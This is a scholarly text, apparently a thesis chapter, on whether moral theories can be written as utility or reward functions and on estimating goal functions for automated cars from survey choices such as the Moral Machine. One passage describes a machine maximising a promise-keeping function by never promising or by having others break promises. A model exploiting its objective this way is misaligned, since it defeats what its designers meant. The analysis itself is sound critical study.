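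## Can every moral theory be written as a utility function?

A car that runs on utilitarian values and a car that runs on residents' values both maximise a number, so utilitarianism and a descriptive framework might differ only in notation. Philosophers have studied more generally whether every moral theory, even one that just forbids lying, can be "consequentialised", or rewritten as maximising a utility function. If every theory can, we can infer very little about what kind of theory augmented utilitarianism is from its use of a utility function.

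### Moving the act into the outcome

*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes James Dreier's recipe for rewriting a moral theory, which is to take the features of an act that are relevant under the theory and count them among the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, "a promise has been broken" becomes a bad feature of the outcome. An outcome must therefore include more than what the act causes, and Brown takes it to be the entire possible world that would exist if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. The rewriting succeeds if the same acts are right and wrong under the new theory as under the old one.

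Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes Douglas Portmore's motive for consequentializing as a wish to keep what people find attractive in utilitarianism without its unwelcome verdicts. The attractive part is roughly the idea that bringing about the best outcome is always permissible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a harder case. Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises, but only by breaking his own. Many people think he should keep his promise. If every broken promise scores −1, keeping his promise leads to a total of −2 and breaking it to −1, so breaking it maximizes the function. Raising the penalty for all broken promises doesn't help, because two are still twice as bad as one. The description of the outcome also has to include whose promise was broken. If Abe's own broken promise scores −2.5 and other people's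 score −1 each, keeping his promise has the higher total, −2 rather than −2.5.

Bert would need a different function, with the −2.5 attached to his own promises. The usual justification is that people have a special responsibility for their own actions. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, argues that this contrast between agent-centred and agent-neutral theories matters more than whether a theory is consequentialist.

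Even this function would let Abe break one promise today to stop himself from breaking two next year, since −2.5 is better than −5. If the theory forbids that as well, the function has to single out promises that Abe breaks now, so it changes with the date. It would also let him break a promise to stop three other people from breaking theirs. An absolute prohibition needs an infinite penalty, and then any act that has a chance, however small, of breaking a promise has an expected score of minus infinity.

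Some philosophers consequentialise for a practical reason that also applies to machines. Seth Lazar, whom the encyclopedia quotes, does it so that a theory of duties can use decision theory when information is imperfect. But the rewriting can add moral content that the original theory lacked. When Abe knows what will happen, any penalty between 2 and 3 gives the same verdicts. He should keep his promise if breaking it would save two others, and break it if that would save three. Suppose instead that an act would certainly save two promises and has an 80% chance of breaking Abe's. With a penalty of 2.2, the expected penalty is 1.76, which is less than the 2 gained by saving the others, so he should do it. With a penalty of 2.8, the expected penalty is 2.24, so he should not. A theory that covers only cases where the outcome is known doesn't determine which penalty is right.

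### What a single ranking cannot represent

Brown wants to make consequentialising as easy as possible and still finds limits. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that, in every situation, the right acts are those that lead to the highest-ranked world available. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

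- **Agent neutrality.** If two people face the same options, the same options are right for both. Abe's theory fails this condition. Between a world in which only Abe breaks a promise and one in which only Bert does, Abe must choose the second and Bert the first.
- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always right. A theory with several absolute prohibitions fails if somebody can end up unable to obey them all.
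- **Dominance.** If x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is wrong in every situation where x is available.

Brown's example of a theory that violates dominance is a form of *satisficing*, or settling for what is good enough. An act is right if its total well-being is at least 80% of every alternative's total. If the options total 100, 80 and 120, an act needs at least 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If the 120 is replaced by 60, an act needs only 80, so both are right. No fixed ranking can put the option worth 100 above the one worth 80 in the first situation and rank them equally in the second.

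Other philosophers dispute these limits. Peterson (2010) argues in *A Royal Road to Consequentialism?* that all moral theories can be consequentialised. Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that constraints like Abe's are consistent even with a consequentialist theory whose values are the same for everyone. One could also give each person a separate ranking, but Brown objects that there would then be no single good for everyone to maximise.

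A designer can ignore that objection, because a machine needs only its own function. Dominance need not be an obstacle either, because the starting state in U(s, a, s') determines which acts are available. The function can therefore assign 1 to every act that reaches at least 80% of the best available total and 0 to the rest.

### When every theory fits

That solution works for almost any moral theory. If a theory always permits at least one act, a function can score permitted acts 1 and forbidden acts 0. The highest-scoring acts will always be the ones the theory permits, but nobody can write the function without already knowing the theory's verdicts. Brown describes the worry that consequentialism would then be empty, since "maximise the good" would mean no more than "do what is right". He answers that consequentialism, as he defines it, excludes some theories and therefore has content.

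Dreier accepts much of what worries Brown. In later work, which Schroeder discusses, he holds that a theory and its rewritten version are "notational variants", just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Schroeder replies that a moral theory also explains why acts are right. He borrows an example from Robert Nozick, in which one principle tells people to maximise the happiness of all living beings and another forbids them to sacrifice human beings for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and a gain for one being can make up for a loss for another, while the prohibition only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. A single score can reproduce the verdicts, but it doesn't show that they come from two different sources.

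Ruling out no moral theory is less of a problem for a descriptive framework, which ought to have room for many moralities, but it does limit what the framework can explain. If every set of judgements fits some function, finding one that fits the residents' judgements is no evidence about how they think. Researchers can test only the restrictions they add, for example that harm and lawbreaking have separate weights that are added together, or that those weights stay the same from one street to another.

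### Is a transition more than an outcome?

Aliman and Kester deny in a footnote that they are consequentialising other theories. The footnote cites Peterson but gives no argument, though their papers suggest two reasons. First, a consequentialiser starts with a theory and tries to preserve its verdicts, whereas they start with evaluators and try to model their reactions. Second, they complain that agent-relative consequentialism seems to assume that people understand "better relative to Abe" before they have any theory of it. In their own framework, measurements of evaluators are supposed to supply the numbers. This second reason is sound, and it is enough to separate their project from Dreier's.

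The other reason is that they score transitions instead of outcomes, and this difference is much smaller than it looks. U(s') has to score the swerve and the cut bend equally only if the final state has no record of what happened. Add a log of the starting state and the act, so that the final state becomes

s* = (s, a, s')

and define V(s*) = U(s, a, s'). V depends only on the final state, yet it gives every transition the same score as U. In the other direction, any function U(s') is simply a U(s, a, s') that ignores the first two entries. Once the history is in the state, neither form can express anything that the other can't. Adding the evaluator makes no difference to this, because U_x is an ordinary function of transitions for any given x.

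*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) presents an outcome-based formal framework. It attaches values to propositions that are true in a state, and explicitly not to the transitions between states. An agent accepts a proposition if the proposition scores high enough on each value the agent cares about. For example, an agent that requires at least 1 for privacy and 2 for law enforcement would reject a proposition that scores 2 for privacy and 1 for law enforcement, but accept one that scores 2 on both. A designer who wanted crossing a solid line to count against an outcome could add the proposition "this car has crossed a solid line", which the act would make true.

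Aliman and Kester's states could contain a similar entry. In their practical version of the formula, a state lists all the parameters that society considers relevant, including legal ones. Their objection to U(s') therefore applies only to state descriptions that omit the history. Writing the act as a separate entry does make a designer less likely to forget it. The substantive difference from utilitarianism is in what utilitarians allow into the function and in their claim that agents ought to maximise it.

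### Tasks that no reward expresses

Reinforcement learning often uses short state descriptions, and the form of the reward function then matters a lot. Aliman and Kester note that engineers use rewards ranging from R(s') to R(s, a, s'). All of these are *Markov* rewards, meaning that they depend only on the latest transition. A designer might specify a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and acts. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that each of these types includes some tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

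Their smallest interesting example has two states and two acts, and the task is to choose a different act in each state. If the names of the acts are swapped in one state, the task is to do the same thing in both, which resembles a rule of fairness. Suppose a car alternates between a northern and a southern district. In each, it can leave pedestrians a wide gap or a narrow one, and the residents accept either as long as both districts are treated alike. Let w₁ and n₁ be the total reward from wide and narrow gaps in the north, and w₂ and n₂ the same for the south. The two fair policies, wide in both and narrow in both, must each score at least as high as any other policy:

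w₁ + w₂ ≥ n₁ + w₂, so w₁ ≥ n₁

n₁ + n₂ ≥ w₁ + n₂, so n₁ ≥ w₁

So w₁ equals n₁, and by the same reasoning w₂ equals n₂. All four policies then earn the same total, including the two unfair ones. The designer can again fix this by adding some history to the state. If the state records which gap the car left last time, the designer can reward the car for leaving the same gap again.

In another of their examples, two policies differ only in a state that the machine never reaches. A car that would run somebody over on a street it never visits receives the same reward as one that would brake there. This matters to anyone who judges an agent by its character, since character includes what the agent would do in situations it never faces.

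Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed as rewards, and the number of such tasks rose when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Their algorithms can efficiently find a suitable reward for a given task and environment or show that none exists.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

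Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out which goals a reward can express. They build on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between *lotteries*, which are options that lead to different results with given probabilities. The theorem has four conditions. Two are completeness and transitivity, which Arrhenius's theorem also requires, applied here to lotteries. The other two are:

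- **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.
- **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. Only the zero point and the unit of u are arbitrary.

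The continuity condition lets us find the numbers. Let "nobody hurt, nothing broken" have a utility of 0 and an injured pedestrian a utility of −10. A resident says what chance of the injury would be as bad as a dent that is sure to happen. If the answer is 20%, the dent has a utility of 0.2 × (−10) = −2, the figure in the car example.

Some moral views violate these conditions. People who would accept no chance of breaking a promise, however large the gain, violate continuity. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one quantity subject to a limit on another can violate independence. For example, a car must keep its expected risk of injury below 10%. The slow route has a benefit of 1 and a risk of 5%, and the fast route has a benefit of 4 and a risk of 15%, so the car takes the slow one. If a coin toss instead decides whether the car makes the trip or stays parked, with no benefit and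 no risk, planning to take the fast route has an expected benefit of 2 and a risk of 7.5%. This is within the limit, so the car now prefers the fast route. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that rewards cannot express goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

The four conditions are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. The reward for each step is simply the utility of the history with that step minus its utility without it. A Markov reward needs a fifth condition. If t is a first transition and h is what follows, the utilities must satisfy

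u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. The first transition can weaken the preferences about what follows but can't reverse them. The fairness rule breaks this condition, because a wide gap in the south is better after a wide gap in the north and worse after a narrow one. Promises cause the same difficulty, since whether Abe should hand over ten euros depends on whether he promised to. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes beyond Abel and colleagues' counterexamples by deriving exact conditions for three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and those concerned with what is possible.

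### Representing choices and pursuing a value

The theorem shows that a function can represent consistent preferences, but not that the agent uses the function or cares about anything it measures. The −2 for the dent summarises which risks the resident would take, and the resident may have decided that by comparing the suffering involved, following a rule of thumb or copying the neighbours. The scores 100, 80 and 0 would represent the same preferences as 0, −2 and −10, so the numbers need not measure anything the resident has in mind.

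*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives an extreme case. Any policy that assigns one act to each state maximises reward if that act earns +1 and every other act earns −1. A car that stops at every green light can therefore be described as maximising reward, but this doesn't mean that it has a purpose in stopping.

Saying that someone *pursues* a value is a stronger claim than saying that a utility function matches their choices. It means that the value guides those choices and that they would look for other ways to promote it if the usual ones failed. If Abe keeps a promise because he gave his word, a function with a penalty of 2.5 for breaking it can match his choice without representing his reason.

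The difference matters in practice if somebody installs Abe's function in a machine, because the machine actually searches for the highest score. It could avoid the penalty by never promising anything, or by getting a colleague to make the promises and break them, which would lower the score by only 1 per broken promise. Abe might regard both as cheating. If so, a function that covered all his preferences would penalise them, but one based only on his dilemma with Bert and Carl would not.

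## Estimating a goal function from people's choices

A descriptive goal function for a real car needs weights obtained from people in place of the invented 10, 3 and 2. Few people can say how many traffic violations are as bad as a broken leg, so researchers ask them to choose between described outcomes and look for the weights that best fit their choices.

### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab and elsewhere opened in June 2016. Visitors see an automated car that will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and they click on the outcome they find preferable. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

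The dilemmas vary nine factors. Six describe the characters: human or pet, many or few, young or old, male or female, fit or overweight, and high or low in social status. The other three are whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them. Each session has 13 dilemmas: two about each of the six character factors and one that is entirely random.

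Awad and colleagues measured each factor by its *average marginal component effect*, the difference it makes to the probability of being spared, averaged over the other features of the dilemmas. For age, the effect is 0.49. One of the two groups always dies, so the young were spared about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were similarly strong. People also favoured women, athletes and executives, but less strongly.

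These effects depend on the mix of dilemmas, so they are not yet the weights of a goal function. If the age dilemmas had also pitted one person against five, more of the choices would have depended on the number of people, and the effect of age would have been smaller.

The effects also differ between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their nine effects and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern cluster, which also had stronger preferences for sparing women and fit people. Respondents in countries with greater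 economic inequality were more inclined to spare people of high status, and respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

Researchers still use the data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) describes how to turn them into weights, 24 for each of 137 countries, by fitting a model in which the probability of choosing an option depends on the difference between the two options' scores. The analysis excluded countries whose weights reproduced less than half of the choices used to fit them, which is a low bar because guessing would reproduce half. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* counts how often each of the 51,122 respondents who answered all 13 dilemmas followed or disregarded the principles of several moral theories, instead of using weights. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses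 the results as a standard for AI systems, by giving language models 10,000 similar dilemmas and measuring how far their nine effects are from the human ones. The standard is a single worldwide average, so a model that matched the Eastern cluster perfectly would still appear to differ from people.

### Objections to the dilemmas

Awad and colleagues warn that the respondents, who chose to visit the site, may not represent their countries. Every death in the dilemmas is also certain, whereas the car on the narrow street has to compare a certain dent with a 70% chance of an injury.

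Gros and colleagues object that the results don't explain the choices. People may spare a child because the child is less able to get out of the way, or because the child has lived for less time. A car would have to act differently depending on the reason, for instance when the choice is between a healthy child and a frail old man. Visitors also could not suggest factors that the designers had left out.

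Another objection is that visitors have to pick one of the two outcomes. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* added a "no preference" button, and people used it in nearly one in five scenarios. The preferences for saving more lives and for saving people who obey the law remained, so the forced choice probably did not create them, but it does hide how many people would rather not choose.

*Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) criticises deriving a rule for every car from one driver's dilemma. A driver who swerves away from five people and into one has made a single choice. If every car in a city did the same, people walking alone there would be at greater risk, and nobody asked the respondents about that. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) argues that using philosophers' thought experiments as benchmarks for the ethical performance of algorithms is a misuse of them.

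People disagree partly about what the data are for. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes people who see the Moral Machine project as a way to collect sociological data from those who want the results to decide how cars behave in accidents. Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) reject the second use in the title of their letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. The Moral Machine team replied in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, that such data should only add to what policymakers know about their constituents' views.

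### Finding out which attributes matter

Gros and colleagues' first experiment examined the reasons behind people's choices. In it, 100 people on a university campus looked at traffic scenes and rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each of ten attributes was to what the car should do. Each type of scene had a *critical* version, in which serious harm was likely, and a *non-critical* version from ordinary driving.

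| Attribute | Average rating, critical scenes | Average rating, non-critical scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Social value of the person | 1.86 | 1.63 |

The car's condition and the law mattered more when nobody was in much danger, so Gros and colleagues suggest that the weights may have to change with the situation. Social value came last, although social status was the fifth most important factor in the Moral Machine. The researchers attribute this partly to their progressive student sample and partly to the forced choice on the website. Another possible reason is that ratings reflect what people think should count, which may differ from what they act on when they choose.

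Participants split 51 to 49 on whether the attributes were complete. The most common suggestion was damage to the surroundings, which Gros and colleagues added as "environmental harm".

In the later comparison of drawings with 3D animations, 65 of the 101 people who watched animations considered the list complete, compared with 52 of the 103 who saw drawings. Animations may make the attributes easier to recognise. However, the people who saw drawings seem to be mostly the participants in the first experiment, since both samples include 73 people aged 18 to 24 and their average ratings are almost identical. The two experiments therefore contain less independent evidence than their sample sizes suggest. Gros and colleagues also report that people judged the animated scenes relevant more often, 75% of the time compared with 62%, but their significance test treats 4,285 judgements from only 204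 people as independent.

Designers can't get the weights from ratings. From a rating of 4.61 for physical harm and 2.42 for legality, a designer can't work out how serious an injury has to be before the car should break the law to avoid it. To find that out, researchers have to make people trade factors off against each other.

### From choices to weights

A *discrete choice experiment* estimates a goal function by asking people to choose between options that differ in several attributes at once. The method comes from econometrics and marketing research, according to *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which applies it to ethical principles for AI. A marketing researcher might offer travellers a cheap slow train and an expensive fast one. If many switch to the fast train once the price difference falls below ten euros, the time saved is worth about ten euros to them.

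The method assumes that people choose the option with the highest utility, but that the researcher can see only part of that utility. For an option A, the visible part is V(A), the sum of the weights of its attributes. The rest is a random term covering whatever the model leaves out, such as a passing mood or a consideration missing from the description. Under a standard assumption about how the random terms vary, the probability of choosing A over B is

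P(A) = exp(V(A)) / (exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)))

This is the *logit model*, the rule that predicted the residents' answers about the solid line, with β set to 1. With more than two options, the model is called *multinomial*, and each option has its own term in the denominator. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores. With two options, the higher-scoring one has a 73% probability of being chosen if the gap is 1 and 98% if the gap is 4.

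A computer estimates the weights by searching for the values that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose two options are identical except that one breaks a traffic law, and 73 people out of 100 choose the legal one. The best estimate of the weight on lawbreaking is then about −1, because a gap of 1 between two options' scores gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance of being chosen. With many attributes and many choices, the computer has to find all the weights together.

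The size of the weights also depends on how consistently people choose. If the same people had answered more carelessly, perhaps only 60 would have chosen the legal option, and the estimate would have shrunk to about −0.4 even though nobody's values had changed. Comparing the weights of two separately fitted models is therefore risky. Gros and colleagues do this when they conclude that moral responsibility counts for more in critical scenes than in non-critical ones.

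### The Dutch experiment

Gros and colleagues published a discrete choice experiment in December 2025 with 89 participants from a Dutch university campus. Most were students, and 80% were aged 18 to 24. The researchers excluded two people who failed attention checks and analysed the other 87 participants' responses. The full set of 30 scenarios had 12 critical and 18 non-critical ones, and each participant received 24 of them. Every scenario described in words two actions the car could take, and included a third option in which it took no action.

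The descriptions used six attributes with four levels each. Five had consistently received high ratings before, and the sixth was environmental harm. *Fair innings* is the idea that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life, so that losing a young person is a greater injustice. In this experiment, it amounts to the age of the person harmed. The weights for critical scenes are:

| Attribute | Weight of each level |
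|---|---|
| Physical harm | severe injury 0.45; death −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | moderate distress −0.99; severe trauma −1.54 |
| Responsibility of the person harmed | full 0; partial −1.40; none −1.89; victim of external factors, such as a push −1.47 |
| Fair innings | 80 or older 0; 50 to 70 −0.33; 20 to 49 −1.77; child −1.30 |
| Legality of the car's action | legal 0; minor infraction −1.71; moderate infraction −1.24; severe violation −1.87 |
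| Environmental harm | minimal 0; low 0.49; moderate −0.41; high −0.60 |

Every critical option involved either a severe injury or a death, so only the difference of 1.15 between their weights is meaningful. The positive weight for a severe injury doesn't mean that participants liked injuries.

Some of the weights are in a strange order. A minor infraction, such as briefly entering a bus lane, carries a larger penalty than a moderate one, such as speeding through a residential area by 10 to 20 km/h. Harming a child carries a smaller penalty than harming a 30-year-old. The standard errors are large enough that both reversals could be due to the small sample, but a car using these weights would still speed through a residential area to avoid briefly entering a bus lane.

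### Harm first

The car first uses a rule to compare the physical harm of its two options. Gros and colleagues put "no harm" and "minor injury" in a low-harm group, and "severe injury" and "death" in a high-harm group. If the options are in different groups, the car takes the low-harm one whatever else is at stake. It uses the weights only if both are in the same group, with one set for critical scenes and another for non-critical ones.

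The rule comes from a pilot study with ten people, in which physical harm consistently dominated the other attributes. In the main experiment, no scenario offered a choice between the two groups, because Gros and colleagues expected everyone to pick the less harmful option and reveal nothing about the other attributes. This made the design more efficient, but the experiment therefore never tested the rule that overrides all the other judgements of its 87 participants. When asked afterwards, all of them said that physical harm should always be taken into account, which supports giving physical harm a weight, but not necessarily letting it override everything else.

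The rule raises a difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. Adding a bonus to every low-harm option incorporates the rule into a single goal function. With the published weights, the worst low-harm option scores −5.72 and the best high-harm option scores −0.05, so any bonus above 5.67 gives the same choices as the rule when the outcomes are known.

But suppose one manoeuvre is certain to have a low-harm outcome with a score of −2. Another has a 90% chance of a low-harm outcome with a score of 0 and a 10% chance of a high-harm outcome with a score of −4. If low-harm outcomes get a bonus of 6, the expected scores are 4 and 5, so the car chooses the second manoeuvre. If the bonus is 40, they are 38 and 35.6, so it chooses the first. The experiment doesn't show which bonus is right, and a real car can almost never predict an outcome with certainty.

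### One decision worked through

Suppose a car's brakes have failed and it has two options, both with minimal environmental harm:

- **Option A** kills a person over 80 who ran into the road without looking. It causes severe trauma, and the car breaks no law.
- **Option B** severely injures a blameless adult aged between 20 and 49. It causes moderate distress, and the car commits a severe violation by driving on the wrong side of the road.

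Both options are in the high-harm group, so the car uses the weights for critical scenes:

V(A) = −0.70 − 1.54 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = −2.24

V(B) = 0.45 − 0.99 − 1.89 − 1.77 − 1.87 + 0 = −6.07

The fitted model also has a constant for each option, which captures any general tendency to pick the first or the second. Without these constants, the gap is 3.83, and the probability that a participant chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−3.83)), or about 98%. A car that maximised the function would choose A and kill the older person.

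Changing one fact at a time shows what produces this result. If option B were legal, its score would rise to −4.20, and 88% would still choose A. If the younger adult had also run into the road without looking, B would score −2.31, and the choice would split 52% to 48%. In that case, the function rates the death of someone over 80, with severe trauma, about as bad as a severe injury to a younger adult, with moderate distress.

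The weights also imply that the car should sometimes kill someone rather than break the law. Suppose a person will die if the car drives legally but will be severely injured if it commits a severe violation, and everything else is equal. The first option scores −0.70 on these two attributes and the second scores 0.45 − 1.87 = −1.42. The function therefore selects the option in which the person dies, and predicts that 67% of participants would do the same. This is hard to reconcile with what participants said afterwards, when they most often named physical harm as the attribute that guided their choices and only 13% thought that legality should always count.

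Several explanations are possible. Participants may have looked for the less illegal option because the physical harm was serious either way, or they may not have noticed what their choices implied overall. The estimates could also be wrong, since the model assumes that a violation has the same weight whatever else happens. Gros and colleagues did not test for *interactions*, in which the weight of one attribute depends on the level of another. Some participants described such interactions, for example by saying they cared less about whether somebody had caused the danger if that person was a child.

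### How well the function fits

Gros and colleagues tested the function's predictions with *five-fold cross-validation*. They divided the choices into five parts, estimated the weights from four of them, predicted the choices in the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Excluding the 3.4% of answers in which people chose neither action, the function predicted 63.8% of choices correctly on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The results for the five parts ranged from 57.5% to 66.6%.

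This accuracy was measured with smaller models, not with the weights in the table. Many of the original estimates were *collinear*, meaning that the data could not separate them well. Correlations were stronger than 0.8 for 13 pairs of estimates in the critical model and 30 pairs in the non-critical model. Before testing, Gros and colleagues therefore dropped or merged levels until each model had about 14 parameters instead of 23 or 25. The levels they removed from the critical model included the moderate infraction and the age group of 50 to 70.

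The setup of the larger models was part of the problem. A logit model depends only on differences between scores, so one level of each attribute has to be fixed as a reference point. The 23 parameters in the critical model include every level in the table and all three constants, so nothing is fixed and many different sets of numbers fit the choices equally well.

The larger models' *rho-squared* values make their fit look better than it is. Rho-squared is 0 for a model that assigns equal probability to all the options and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. It was 0.43 for critical scenes and 0.46 for non-critical ones, which Gros and colleagues interpret as a strong fit. But people hardly ever chose the third option, and a model based only on this fact, with the two actions treated as equally likely, would already have a rho-squared of about 0.26.

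Disagreement between participants limits how accurate any such function can be. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 0 if people agree no more than by chance and 1 if they always agree. They found a value of 0.29, well below the 0.67 that researchers usually require for even tentative conclusions. If the two actions were about equally popular overall, two people given the same scenario picked the same option about 62% of the time, compared with 47% by chance. A function that gives everyone the same answer could then predict at most roughly 79% of the choices between the two actions. The actual accuracy of 63.8% is about halfway between guessing and that limit.

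The function captured something the participants had in common, but it does not describe a shared set of values. Combining such different people into one set of weights also requires deciding how to count them. Gros and colleagues suggest looking for subgroups that agree more, each with its own function, or using a *mixed logit* model, which estimates how the weights vary between people.

### What participants thought of their own answers

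Only 19% of participants said that the six attributes completely defined how a car should decide, while 48% said "maybe" and 33% said no. Some wanted to include harm to the car's occupants, which would fit under physical harm, and others wanted to include social status or damage to the car, which the experiment had left out for simplicity. Many asked for more context, such as the weather or how uncertain the outcomes were. Gros and colleagues reply that a car would take this context into account when it estimates the attributes. That is true of the weather, but the car also has to consider uncertainty when it makes the decision, as the example with the two bonuses shows.

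Age is the clearest case of conflict between what people chose and what they endorsed. It had a large effect on choices in critical scenes, yet many participants doubted that it should count, and only 10% thought a car should always consider it. An ethics commission appointed in Germany also opposed using age, proposing in 2017 that cars should make no distinctions based on personal features.

People's choices are evidence of their values, and so are their doubts about those choices. A descriptive framework doesn't determine which of the two to put in the goal function. If a designer wants to predict what people will pick, age belongs in the function. If the designer wants to model the values people would stand by after thinking about them, the case for including age is weaker, and collecting more choices of the same kind would not show whether to include it.

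This work is the last empirical chapter of Gros's thesis of January 2026. In the thesis, Gros proposes a hybrid system that combines machine learning with explicit reasoning about the attributes, and presents the estimated function as a demonstration that the approach is feasible, not as a finished set of weights. As a next step, Gros and colleagues propose simulating the car's decisions, showing them to people with the reasons for them, and asking whether the decisions are acceptable. The case in which the car kills somebody to avoid a traffic violation would be a good place to start.

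### Unstable answers and missing priorities

Some participants in the Dutch experiment admitted that they might answer differently if they saw the same scenario again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often this happens. In two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, they asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated some questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of the information. When almost everybody agreed about a pair of patients, individuals almost always gave the same answer each time. With controversial pairs, they departed from their own usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time, and more often for pairs they found difficult.

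The logit model's random term combines a person's wavering between answers with disagreement between people. If 80% of answers favour A, everyone may lean towards A and occasionally pick B, or a fifth of the population may firmly believe in B. The weights are the same either way, but a car that always chooses A would wrong a minority only in the second case. Researchers can tell the two cases apart only by asking the same people more than once. Even then, a person's weights may not be stable, since Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to the same participant's answers from different sessions made significantly different predictions.

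People may also not decide by adding up weighted features. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) models how people process each feature before they compare the options. For example, someone choosing which patient receives a kidney may care whether a patient has children but not how many. The resulting models were at least as accurate as the alternatives on real and simulated decisions. They are also more informative for a designer, because two models can predict the same survey answers but make different predictions in cases the survey did not cover.

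A more basic limitation is that each question concerns a single situation, while some of people's priorities concern a rule as a whole, as Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. For example, a resident may think that automated cars should not injure people in poor districts more often than in rich ones. The resident can't express this by choosing between two outcomes on one street, because the right answer there depends on what the cars do elsewhere. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons can reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, even to a researcher who knows that people may have them. The estimated weights would be the same whether or not the residents cared about the poor districts.

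Their second concern is with people who hold several priorities and can't reconcile them, such as someone who has to choose between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers. Forcing an answer hides the conflict, and the researcher may mistake an arbitrary choice for a preference. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report that they were undecided could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. The Dutch experiment had a third option, but it described a car that takes no action, so people torn between the two actions may not have seen it as a way to say they were undecided.

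## The value judgements inside a descriptive framework

Measuring people's values can seem to avoid moral philosophy, since nobody has to decide which values are right. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) argues for this approach on the grounds that philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without settling on any. It proposes predicting how a population would rank a machine's options in a dilemma, then applying a voting rule to those rankings.

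Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a society has many possible overall views, rather than one for a machine to discover, depending on three decisions: *standing*, or whose values count; *measurement*, or how to find out what those people value; and *aggregation*, or how to combine the results. Designers can't leave these decisions to a vote, because a vote requires a list of voters and a way of counting. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) likewise concludes that social choice, the theory of combining individual views into collective decisions, seems unable to settle these questions.

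### Whose values, and how to measure them

Suppose a car learns how fast to drive from the people who ride in it. If they prefer to go fast, they save time, but the extra pollution harms people whose preferences the car never learns. Baum cites an estimate that an automated car's energy efficiency varies by 13% depending on how it drives, which would make a large difference across all the world's cars. Giving all of today's adults a say would still leave out children, who are about a quarter of humanity if childhood ends at 15, and future generations, who will live with the pollution. The Dutch experiment gave standing to 87 people on a university campus.

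*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) suggests that the voters ranking a system's outputs could be ethical principles instead of people, but then somebody has to choose the principles, perhaps through an earlier vote.

Measurement raises similar problems. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that inferred her values from her driving would prioritise speed, while one that relied on a questionnaire would prioritise saving energy. Either set of values could be presented as her true values. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people discount the future. The estimated rates ranged from −6%, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains count for nothing. Much of this variation seems to come from the measurement methods.

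### A sum over everybody

For aggregation, Aliman and Kester give an explicit formula in *Requisite Variety*. The members of a society first agree on how to judge whether a goal function is working, and then on a list of measurable parameters that matter, such as emotional, cultural and legal ones. Each person builds a personal function from the list, and somebody adds these functions together:

U_Total(s, a, s') = Σₙ Σᵢ wₙᵢ fₙᵢ(Cᵢ), where Σᵢ wₙᵢ = 1 for each person n

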